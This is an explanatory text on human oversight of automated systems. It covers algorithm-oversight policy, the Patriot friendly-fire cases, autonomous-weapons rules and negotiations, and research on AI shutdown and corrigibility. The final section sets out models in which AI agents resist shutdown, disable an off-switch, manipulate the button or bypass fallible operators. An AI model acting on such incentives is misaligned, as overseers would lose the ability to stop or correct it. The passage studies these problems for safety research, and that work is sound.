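Ben Green thinks oversight rules can do harm even when they don't change any decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. The policies then legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency that can't defend an algorithm's accuracy can still justify adopting it by pointing to the official who has the final say. When the algorithm harms someone, that official is the obvious person to blame, like the safety driver in Tempe.

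Green proposes moving the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* accepts much of the diagnosis and cites Green on the illusion of control that overseers can create. In response, it specifies when oversight can work and judges it by whether harms become less likely or less severe. To monitor a system, overseers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a workable action must be available at the time.

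These conditions help identify where oversight has failed. A hiring manager with no access to transcription error rates lacks information. A manager who has the rates on the fourth tab of a crowded screen probably won't notice them. A manager who notices them but has 10 hours for 400 interviews can't realistically act on most of them. Each failure needs a different remedy, and more training in automation bias wouldn't fix any of them.

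The conditions may also become harder to meet over time, because using AI can erode the skills needed to oversee it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may have contributed, but it still gives deployers a reason to test their overseers regularly and not just when they start.

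The framework does not fully answer Green. Its contributors applied the template to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that it clarified responsibilities and exposed hidden dependencies, but they did not measure whether it reduced harm. They also do not say what should happen when meaningful oversight isn't achievable. Under Green's proposal, which does cover that case, a city government that wanted to use the interview scorer to hire staff would have to run the trial with planted errors before adopting it, publish the results, and do without the system if its managers missed too many of the errors.

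## Autonomous weapons and human judgment over force

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews operating the Patriot, an American missile defense system, had about a minute to decide whether an object on the screen was about to hit them. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March, killing its two crew members, and an American F/A-18 in April, killing its pilot. The Patriot classified objects using rules that engineers had written and had no learned components, so these deaths show that human control can fail even with conventional automation.

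### What the Patriot crews could see

The Patriot's software misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to MIT Technology Review, the control station displayed the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. A crew looking at a missile icon therefore saw the classification but little of the evidence for it.

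The crew had one independent check, a coded radio query that the Patriot sent to approaching aircraft and that friendly ones were supposed to answer automatically. But a missile doesn't reply, and neither does a friendly aircraft whose equipment has failed. The crew that shot down the Tornado received no reply, and a British inquiry found that they had about one minute to decide. If the target was a missile, as the icon indicated, and they waited, it could destroy their radar and kill them.

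The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, identified three shortfalls. The identification system performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Patriot batteries had weak links to the other radars and aircraft that might have corrected their errors. Their operating protocol was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited the heavy missile attacks the Patriot was built for, but in 30 days of combat it engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

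According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, friendly fire made up 18 per cent of the Patriot's engagements, which matches two aircraft out of eleven targets. As a share of friendly flights, the error rate was about one in 20,000. The two rates differ so much because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a very accurate classifier raises a large share of its alarms over friendly aircraft.

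The Board still judged the missile defence a substantial success and did not recommend giving up automation. It wanted a better identification system, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and more operator control over a battery's major actions. More operator control would have achieved little without the other two measures, because an operator who has one minute to decide, sees a missile icon and hears nothing on the radio will probably approve the launch that the software recommends.

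### Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets out American policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version was still current in late February 2026, when OpenAI cited it by date in an agreement with the department. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Its central rule requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

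This rule doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target. American officials have explained that the appropriate level of human judgment varies with the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise this judgment when they decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

Most US autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Three officials conduct each review, including the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The review also doesn't apply to supervised systems that protect bases or crewed ships and vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. This exemption covers missile-defence batteries like the Patriot.

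The other requirements apply to exempt weapons too. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and try to defeat it, and test it again after changes, which for a learned component should include retraining. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Its interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, show the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

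These are control requirements in outline, but the directive gives no figures for error rates or stopping times. It also does not expressly require displays to show how weak the evidence for a classification is, which the Patriot crews needed to know.

### Judgment and meaningful control

Campaigners and many states prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 introduced into the weapons debate in 2013. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute, sets out the group's three original elements. The operator and the attack's planners must have adequate information about the target area, why a specific object has been suggested as a target, and the likely effects. A person must take a positive action to initiate the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

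Trabucco imagines a drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle that will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. The drone prompts its operator to authorise a strike. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires with one second left, killing six civilians. A planner had earlier authorised the drone to strike by itself in remote areas, and the department could argue that this was an appropriate exercise of judgment. If each engagement counts as an attack, the strike fails Article 36's second element because nobody took a positive action to start it.

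Trabucco objects to all three elements, arguing that the laws of war already require commanders to gather information, that requiring approval for every strike gives up much of the speed that autonomy offers, and that accountability after an attack doesn't change how the weapon behaves. The second objection is persuasive for missile defence but less so for this drone, because if it had treated silence as a refusal, the army would have lost a chance to hit one vehicle.

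Human approval of an attack can be a weaker form of control than it looks, because it depends heavily on what designers and planners did beforehand. For example, a display that reports a 95 per cent probability that the target is an enemy may lead to a different decision from one that stresses the 5 per cent probability that it isn't.

### Control exercised before launch

Suppose an army sends out an aerial weapon to find and destroy military trucks. Before launch, people can limit the types of target it may strike, the area it may search, how long it may search, and how many times it may fire. If the weapon mistakes one civilian vehicle in 500 for a military truck and strikes whatever it takes for one, the chance of at least one mistaken strike on a civilian vehicle is about:

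1 − e^(−n/500)

where n is the number of civilian vehicles it encounters. With invented traffic figures, the chances are:

| Search area | Half an hour | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Road with 60 civilian vehicles an hour | 6 per cent | 76 per cent |
| Desert track with one an hour | 0.1 per cent | 2.4 per cent |

The planner's choice of area and duration changes the risk several hundredfold. A limit of one engagement can't prevent a first mistaken strike, but it prevents any more. These results depend on the error rate, though. If local farmers drive old army trucks and the true error rate is one in 50, the half-hour search over the road has a 45 per cent chance of a mistaken strike.

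Limits on target type are the least dependable because they rely on software to classify targets correctly. Patriot batteries in Iraq were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, but they had no assigned role against aircraft. This limit didn't protect the Tornado or the F/A-18, because the software that applied it had classified both aircraft as missiles. A clock and a navigation system can enforce limits on duration and area without recognising targets, although an enemy may jam satellite navigation.

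Umbrello (2021) argues in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* that control before launch can be enough for meaningful human control, even of fully autonomous weapons. The argument starts from an ordinary air strike on a military compound. Planners choose the target, its coordinates and the bombs, and estimate the harm to civilians. The pilot flies through cloud and rain at night, can't see the compound, and releases the bombs when the onboard computer suggests it. The bombs then guide themselves by satellite. Umbrello concludes that most of the control lies with the military organisation, because the pilot decides so little.

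Umbrello adds a second level of control in the weapon's design by applying the Delft theory's tracking and tracing conditions. If both levels are sound, a machine can replace the pilot without reducing meaningful control, and greater autonomy may increase it. Commanders and planners would have to take part in the design, because the weapon must respond to their reasons, among others.

The comparison is weaker than it seems because the compound doesn't move and people had already chosen it. When a weapon searches for a type of target, the user "does not choose, or even know" the specific target, according to a description quoted in Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024). The planners' estimate of civilian harm then applies to an area and a type of target, and nobody has assessed the particular truck that the weapon strikes. Umbrello accepts that planning may be insufficient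 for ground weapons, which often meet changing situations, and relies on good design to compensate. But an aerial weapon searching for trucks has the same problem, so whether a person identified the target before launch matters more than whether the weapon operates in the air or on the ground.

*A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI* (Assaad and Hepworth, 2025) applies human control during planning, design, development and deployment. At each stage, named people check the legal and policy requirements, consider the training and role of everyone involved, and update a risk assessment. Its example is a hypothetical command system that coordinates drones, ground vehicles and crewed platforms. Planners first decide what the system may do and what the commander's role is. Designers then look for conflicts between the rules that apply to each platform. Developers test the platforms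 separately and together, because a platform that works alone may fail when combined with others, and they include the commander in the tests. After deployment, staff assess the risks in each new environment and recertify models whose data have changed.

Joint tests of this kind are a good way to expose weak links between air-defence systems, but exposing a fault does not ensure that it gets fixed. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that the identification system's poor performance in training had never led to a lasting repair. A lifecycle process needs someone with the authority to hold back a weapon until its developers have fixed such a fault.

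Assaad and Hepworth also keep a human in control after the mission begins. Their commander authorises each action and monitors whether the threat is still valid. If the commander makes no decision, the system takes no further action, which is the opposite of what Trabucco's drone does. Designers set that default long before any mission, but its value is that it gives a person the last decision.

Control before launch is most convincing when people have identified the target, little can change before impact, and something other than the target classifier enforces the limits. A long search for moving targets among civilians meets none of these conditions. In such a search, people also need a way to call off the weapon, and enough information and time to know when to use it.

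### The UN negotiations

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch worked on a draft text. By December 2025, the group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined two rival wordings.

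Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to retain two of the measures for human control in the July 2026 draft. One allows only a human to change a weapon's target and mission parameters, and the other requires that people be able to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supported both measures in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), along with the draft's requirement for testing in realistic and varied environments. It also endorsed a ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

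The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, records what some delegates thought the report had lost. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions and fundamental changes. Panama regretted the lack of guidance on how to apply human judgment in practice. France said the matters still to settle included limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters.

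The order of the words had apparently changed too. American and Turkish delegates referred to "control and human judgment", although Human Rights Watch had asked for "human" to apply to both nouns. Read literally, the new phrase does not specify whether the control must be human. France nevertheless took the report to confirm that humans exercise control over these weapons, while Italy understood that this control could be direct or indirect.

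In a United Nations transcript of the experts' last day, the chair explained that whether the report covers a weapon depends on what the weapon can do, not on what its designers intended. If personnel pick out a particular enemy formation, they have chosen the targets themselves. If they specify only a category, such as tanks, and the weapon determines which objects to engage, it counts as autonomous. Türkiye stated for the record that, in its view, the wording on control creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control.

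In November the treaty's members had to decide what to do with this text. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty because major military powers, including the United States and Russia, opposed it. They instead gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding.

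Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though Jurist describes those 98 as supporting or open to negotiating one. In September, India had wanted a mandate that allowed enough time for further deliberation, and China had wanted one that all sides could accept. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate.

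The experts now have to draft an instrument, not just a list of its possible elements, which is some progress. But the consensus rule still applies, so any state that blocked a binding treaty in 2026 can block one again in 2028.

### Prohibit, regulate or rely on existing law

Few governments or organisations want to ban every weapon that can select its own targets, since that would include missile defences that many countries rely on. Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president called for bans on autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and on those that target people. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) also calls for a ban on any system that inherently lacks meaningful human control.

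The ICRC gives several reasons for banning autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, because wounded and surrendering soldiers are protected just as civilians are. Police might also adopt these weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort, and criminals and armed groups might acquire them. Under a ban, no machine would have to determine whether a person is surrendering, but people could still die inside the vehicles and buildings that autonomous weapons could strike.

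Supporters of regulation want restrictions on the autonomous weapons that remain lawful. *CCW MSP 2025 WP.5* (2025), a working paper from a group of states, calls the combination of bans and restrictions a "two-tier" approach. One restriction the ICRC wants back in the text would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. An army can lawfully attack a civilian bus while it carries troops, but the bus, unlike a tank, may have returned to civilian use by the time a weapon finds it. The rule would make the limits set before launch more reliable, though it wouldn't help when the software misidentifies an object, as it did in Iraq.

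Opponents of new binding rules answer that the laws of war already apply to every weapon. These laws require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. Russia said at the September meeting that human control is important for compliance, but that each state should choose the form of control. It also said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. The United States wanted further work on how existing rules apply, along with voluntary exchanges about national practice. Trabucco adds that the laws of war don't explicitly require human control, so a weapon that passes a legal review may be lawful without it.

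That last argument depends heavily on the legal review. The United States and France both told the September meeting that states had not yet agreed on reviews of modified weapons. The gap is most serious for learned components, because retraining can change what a weapon attacks. Until states agree on when a modified weapon needs a new review, existing law sets no common standard for the weapons most likely to change. Binding rules could set one, but they would achieve little if the main military powers did not join. This is the best argument for continuing with a consensus forum, even though it is slow.

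### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also limit the use of their technology by contract. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The company refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026, the Pentagon demanded that it permit all lawful uses.

In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he refused to support fully autonomous weapons because current AI models were not reliable enough for them and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to improve reliability.

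Pentagon officials replied that they did not intend to use AI for either purpose and that laws and department policy already governed both. Their main objection was that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out, and that commanders could not depend on a supplier that might refuse in a crisis. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts the use of a supplier's products in defence work.

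Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted a preliminary injunction, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other statute while it considered the case. The court gave more weight to the government's interest in choosing its AI suppliers during a military conflict than to the company's financial losses.

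These interim rulings concerned retaliation and procurement, and neither court decided whether an AI model could safely select targets. Anthropic's position was stricter than Directive 3000.09, which lets the department develop a fully autonomous weapon if it passes senior review and testing. But a contract restrains only the company that signs it, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of Hegseth's announcement. The department can also revise or waive parts of the directive. A limit that outlasts a change of supplier or policy would have to come from legislation or a treaty.

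## The off-switch game: when an AI agent has reason to accept shutdown

An AI agent, meaning software that plans its own steps towards a goal, could act to keep itself running. If a shutdown would leave its goal unmet, the agent may select a step that makes a shutdown less likely. A factory robot or a taxiing aircraft may also fail to stop, but it doesn't choose its actions in order to keep running.

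Since about 2010, researchers have studied how to build agents without an incentive to resist shutdown, mostly using small mathematical models. In these models, "reason", "belief" and "preference" describe the calculation that picks the agent's action and don't imply that the agent has feelings.

### Why a goal can favour staying on

Suppose an agent scores one point for each parcel it sorts. It can sort 100 parcels in a shift, but there is a one in ten chance that the operator will stop it before it starts, so its expected score is 90. Making the stop impossible would raise the expected score to 100. An agent that simply maximises its expected score will do this whenever it loses fewer than 10 points by doing so, even though nobody programmed it to preserve itself. "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of this point, quoted in *The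 Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016).

According to the summary by Zhang, Li and colleagues in *SurvAIval* (2026), Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that if shutdown ends everything for the agent, most possible reward functions favour avoiding it on average. But a count of possible goals doesn't show which goal a particular agent will have, an objection that *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) develops. Thorstad adds in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that an agent may have several goals, and one of them, such as respect for human preferences, could outweigh the benefit of staying on.

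Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to close this gap with a model of training. They assume that training fixes the agent's rewards in familiar situations and that all possible values of the other rewards are equally likely. If the agent gives enough weight to the future, swapping two rewards turns any reward function that favours shutdown in an unfamiliar situation into an equally likely one that favours staying on. When there are many ways of staying on, only a small minority of reward functions favour shutdown.

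Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood, because trained models apply what they have learned to new cases. A model that would refuse to steal a garden snake will probably refuse to steal an albino snake too, even if no albino snake appeared in its training data. This is a good reply to the claim that most trained agents will avoid shutdown, but it does not apply to the parcel example, where the agent's goal is known and gives no weight to the operator's wishes.

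### Three moves and the value of waiting

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues changed the goal. Their robot tries to maximise value for a human but is uncertain how much the human would value a proposed action. Call that value U. The robot has three moves:

- act at once and bypass the human, which is worth U;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off.

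Assume first that the human knows U and never makes a mistake. The human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting yields whichever is larger, U or 0. Before the robot knows the answer, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. Without the human, the robot would have to choose between acting and switching off on the basis of the average alone, which is worth max(E[U], 0). Waiting is never worse:

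E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The inequality holds because max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0 in every case, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. Waiting improves on acting by the expected harm that the human prevents, and on switching off by the expected benefit that the human allows. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, with some probability of each, both gains are above zero and waiting is strictly best.

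The robot has reason to leave the switch working because the human's decision to use it carries information about U that the robot lacks. If lightning controlled the switch instead, and was equally likely to turn the robot off whether the action was good or bad, waiting would only risk losing a good action.

### A human who makes mistakes

Now let the action be worth +10 with probability p and −20 otherwise, and let the human make the wrong decision with probability e, whichever outcome is in store. Acting is worth 10p − 20(1 − p). Waiting earns 10 when the action is good and the human allows it, and loses 20 when the action is bad and the human allows it by mistake:

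value of waiting = 10p(1 − e) − 20(1 − p)e

If p is 0.6, acting is worth −2 and waiting is worth 6 − 14e. The robot's best alternative to waiting is to switch itself off, which is worth 0, so waiting is better as long as e is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. If p is 0.9, acting is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9 − 11e. Acting is now the best alternative, so waiting is better only if e is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent.

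| Probability that the action is good | Acting | Waiting, perfect human | Waiting, human wrong 10% of the time | Highest error rate at which waiting wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 4.6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 7.9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 2% |

The more confident the robot is, therefore, the more accurate the human must be for it to defer. When the human is not accurate enough, a robot with p at 0.6 switches itself off, which is inconvenient but safe, while one with p at 0.9 or 0.99 goes ahead without asking. A robot that was 99 per cent confident would bypass an operator with the one-in-ten failure rate that HSE assumes.

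If the robot's confidence is justified, bypassing the operator gives better results on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But suppose the robot is 99 per cent confident when the true probability is only 0.6. It then acts without waiting for the fallible human, and the average result is −2 instead of 4.6.

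Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of mistakes, in which the human errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[slope of π] − |μ| × Pr(C)

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's decision responds to the real value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the overruling were random. A robot with no uncertainty has only the second term left, so it defers only to a human who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that, with an imperfectly rational human, the robot must be uncertain if it is to leave its switch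 alone.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that knows too little about what people value can't pick a useful action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grew faster when the robot had more actions to choose from. They also assume that the switch is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot could learn about U another way, it might have reason to disable the switch, get that information, and then decide for itself.

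### A wrong reward function

The robot in the off-switch game may be uncertain about an action's value, but the true value is among the possibilities it considers. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) removes that assumption. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, the true value of a risky action is 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. A safe action is worth 1. In one robot out of ten, a programming error has turned the minus sign into a plus.

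If θ is 1, the risky action is worth −50, and the human orders the robot to stop. The faulty robot may infer from the order that θ is 1, but its formula then gives the action a value of 54, so it carries on. This combination occurs 5 per cent of the time and lowers the average score by 2.5 points. Nothing else in the game is worth more than 2 points, so the human expects a net loss whatever orders they give.

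Carey compared this with a robot that obeys a stop command automatically, without calculating whether stopping is worthwhile. The human can then order the safe action. A correct robot performs it and scores 1 point, while the human stops any robot that disobeys, which scores 0. The average rises to 0.9. This safeguard needs one small part to work, whereas the off-switch game needs the whole reward function and all the robot's starting beliefs to be right. Factories keep the stop circuit separate from the controller for much the same reason. However, Carey also shows that the loss returns if the faulty robot can avoid situations where the automatic stop works.

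*Human Control* (2023) later proved that a CIRL agent will shut down whenever a vigilant human would ask it to, if a demanding set of conditions holds. These include that the human never requests shutdown when it isn't needed and that the agent knows what the human has observed. A remote operator who sometimes stops a robot out of caution violates the first of these two conditions.

### Misleading signals

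*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) keeps the reward function unchanged and questions whether the human's signal is reliable. In its example, a digital assistant called Rob must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob's beliefs about the value of the booking are spread evenly from −10 to 90, so it is 90 per cent sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. Asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects her preference. If the answer is misleading with probability ε, the expected value of asking falls to 40.5 − 41ε, and booking without asking is better when ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent.

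The robot in the earlier example was 90 per cent confident and tolerated an error rate of 18 per cent. Rob is equally confident but tolerates a much lower rate, because it expects its mistakes to do little harm. An unwanted booking has an average value of −5 and a wanted one 45, so a false "no" loses much more than a correct "no" saves. An agent will therefore be least inclined to ask when it rates the possible harm as small, and the designers may have got that rating wrong.

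Misleading signals are common, since a microphone may garble a person's answer and people lie about their preferences, sometimes to themselves. Neth considers the reply that an agent should not defer to unreliable people. That is sensible if the agent's starting beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly, and specifying the right starting beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard.

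Neth also objects that an agent may not value the information at all. The theorem that free information never hurts assumes an agent that maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. An agent designed to give extra weight to worst cases can rationally turn information down, because the information might mislead it. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so real agents will at best approximate it. These points show that the guarantee can fail, but not how often. The hotel example is more worrying in practice, because it requires only a confident agent and a human who is wrong slightly more than once in a hundred answers.

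### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the human knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the human and the agent different information and finds that an agent may have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human.

In one example, an agent has obtained code to delete some files from a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

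| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the person can't tell which type of code it is proposing. With version 1.0 the average result of running it is −1, so the person refuses. With version 2.0 the average is 2, so the person agrees. The average payoff across both versions is 1. The best plan is for the agent to run legacy code without asking and to wait only with modern code, which raises the average payoff to 7/4. Running legacy code is fairly safe, and because the agent asks only about modern code, the person knows what each request concerns and can judge it correctly.

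Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, or the agent less, can make the agent defer less, contrary to what one might expect. A limited channel for messages between them can have the same effect. But if the agent can report everything it has observed, the best plan can leave every decision to the human. In the file example, an agent that also stated the type of code could always wait, and the person would approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. This is a strong argument for giving operators the evidence behind a proposal, which the Patriot crews in Iraq lacked.

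The model also assumes that asking the human has no downside, but a car that waits at a dark traffic light for a remote assistant loses time. In the example where p is 0.9, if waiting lost the agent more than 2 points, it would act without asking even a human who never makes mistakes.

### Corrigibility and utility indifference

A different approach is to directly remove the agent's incentive to resist shutdown, without relying on what it thinks of the human's judgment. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. It must at least tolerate their attempts to alter it or turn it off, and must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair or report any broken safety measure. It must also preserve its creators' ability to correct it and any new systems it builds.

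They tested this idea on an agent with a shutdown button. The agent has one score for its ordinary work, U_N, and another for shutting down, U_S, which applies once someone presses the button. If shutting down scores too low, the agent has an incentive to stop people from pressing the button. If it scores too high, the agent has an incentive to get the button pressed, perhaps by behaving badly enough to alarm its programmers.

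Utility indifference is an attempt to balance the two exactly. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined people who could destroy an AI at the first hint of defection, and an AI that was indifferent to whether they did. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent's score is

- U_N, if nobody presses the button;
- U_S + E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed], if someone does.

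The correction compensates the agent for the work it expects to lose and cancels what it expects to gain from shutting down. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it won't accept any loss in its ordinary work to change the chance of a press.

The same balance makes the agent behave as if nobody will ever press the button, so it won't give up anything to keep the button useful. For example, if it writes software to run heavy machinery on a building site, it won't accept even a tiny delay to make those machines obey the shutdown command.

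The other flaw appears when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose the agent will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it arranges for the button to be pressed whenever the coin lands tails, the button goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The compensation is therefore 10, and the agent expects 10 however the coin lands. Such an agent has reason to cause its own shutdown after bad news and to block shutdown after good news. Soares and colleagues thought that calculating the compensation differently might fix this flaw, but that the first was harder to remove.

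### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, examine how repeated interruptions affect an agent that learns by trial and error. In their example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. These interruptions unintentionally change the robot's task. Outdoor work now earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

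An agent is safely interruptible if this effect disappears with time, so that it eventually acts as though nobody would interrupt it again. Whether it does so can depend on one term in the learning rule. Both of the standard methods they examine keep a table of values Q for each action a in each situation s, and both adjust the old value towards a target, in which r is the reward just received and γ is a discount on the future:

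- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q available in the next situation
- Sarsa: r + γ × the Q of the action the agent actually takes next

An interruption forces the agent's next action. Q-learning's updates don't depend on which action that was, so Orseau and Armstrong could prove that it is already safely interruptible. Sarsa isn't, because it learns from the forced action, but it becomes safely interruptible if its updates instead use the action it would have chosen without the interruption. The proofs require the agent to keep exploring, so early interruptions must sometimes fail to take effect, which a factory would not accept in an emergency stop. The probability of failure shrinks towards zero over time.

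Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether their result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly without a table of values. The question matters because developers commonly train language models with methods of this family. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have specified the reward correctly, so their result keeps interruptions from distorting what an agent learns but does not correct a bad goal.

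### Preferences with gaps

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Elliott Thornley considers how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems showing that agents that satisfy some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when doing so hinders their other goals. The first theorem, as Thorstad sets it out, covers an agent that can influence the pressing and cares only about the results. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will try to cause it if it prefers what it expects with the button pressed.

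Exact indifference is too fragile to solve this. Suppose an agent is indifferent between sorting 3 parcels before an early shutdown and sorting 10 in a full shift, but prefers sorting 4 parcels before an early shutdown to sorting 3. If its preferences are consistent, it must also prefer 4 parcels and an early shutdown to 10 parcels and a full shift, so one extra parcel gives it a reason to prefer being shut down.

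Thornley's solution is to drop the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. The agent's preferences are incomplete because it ranks two outcomes only if it runs for the same length of time in both. It prefers 4 parcels to 3 within a short run and 11 to 10 within a long one. But it has no preference between any short run and any long one, and adding a parcel to either run doesn't create a preference.

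Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents to behave this way in simple grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. The training reward encourages the agent to choose at random between a short and a long game, and to collect as many coins as it can in whichever it gets. Thorstad reports that the agents came close to the best possible score on both measures.

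Thorstad objects that this imposes a heavy "safety tax". If the longer game offers a thousand more coins, the agent still chooses it only about half the time. A delivery robot with such preferences might have no reason to recharge its battery. The loss of usefulness is smaller when people decide how long a system runs, as they do for most machines, but considerable for an agent whose job includes deciding when a long project is finished.

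Thorstad also doubts that the first theorem shows what its supporters need it to show. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to leaving it, but still drop it when its owner says so. Similarly, an agent that prefers to keep running may come to prefer shutting down once a person asks it to, either because it gives weight to human wishes or because the request is evidence of danger. The off-switch game models the second reason, which therefore has the weaknesses that Carey and Neth found in the game.

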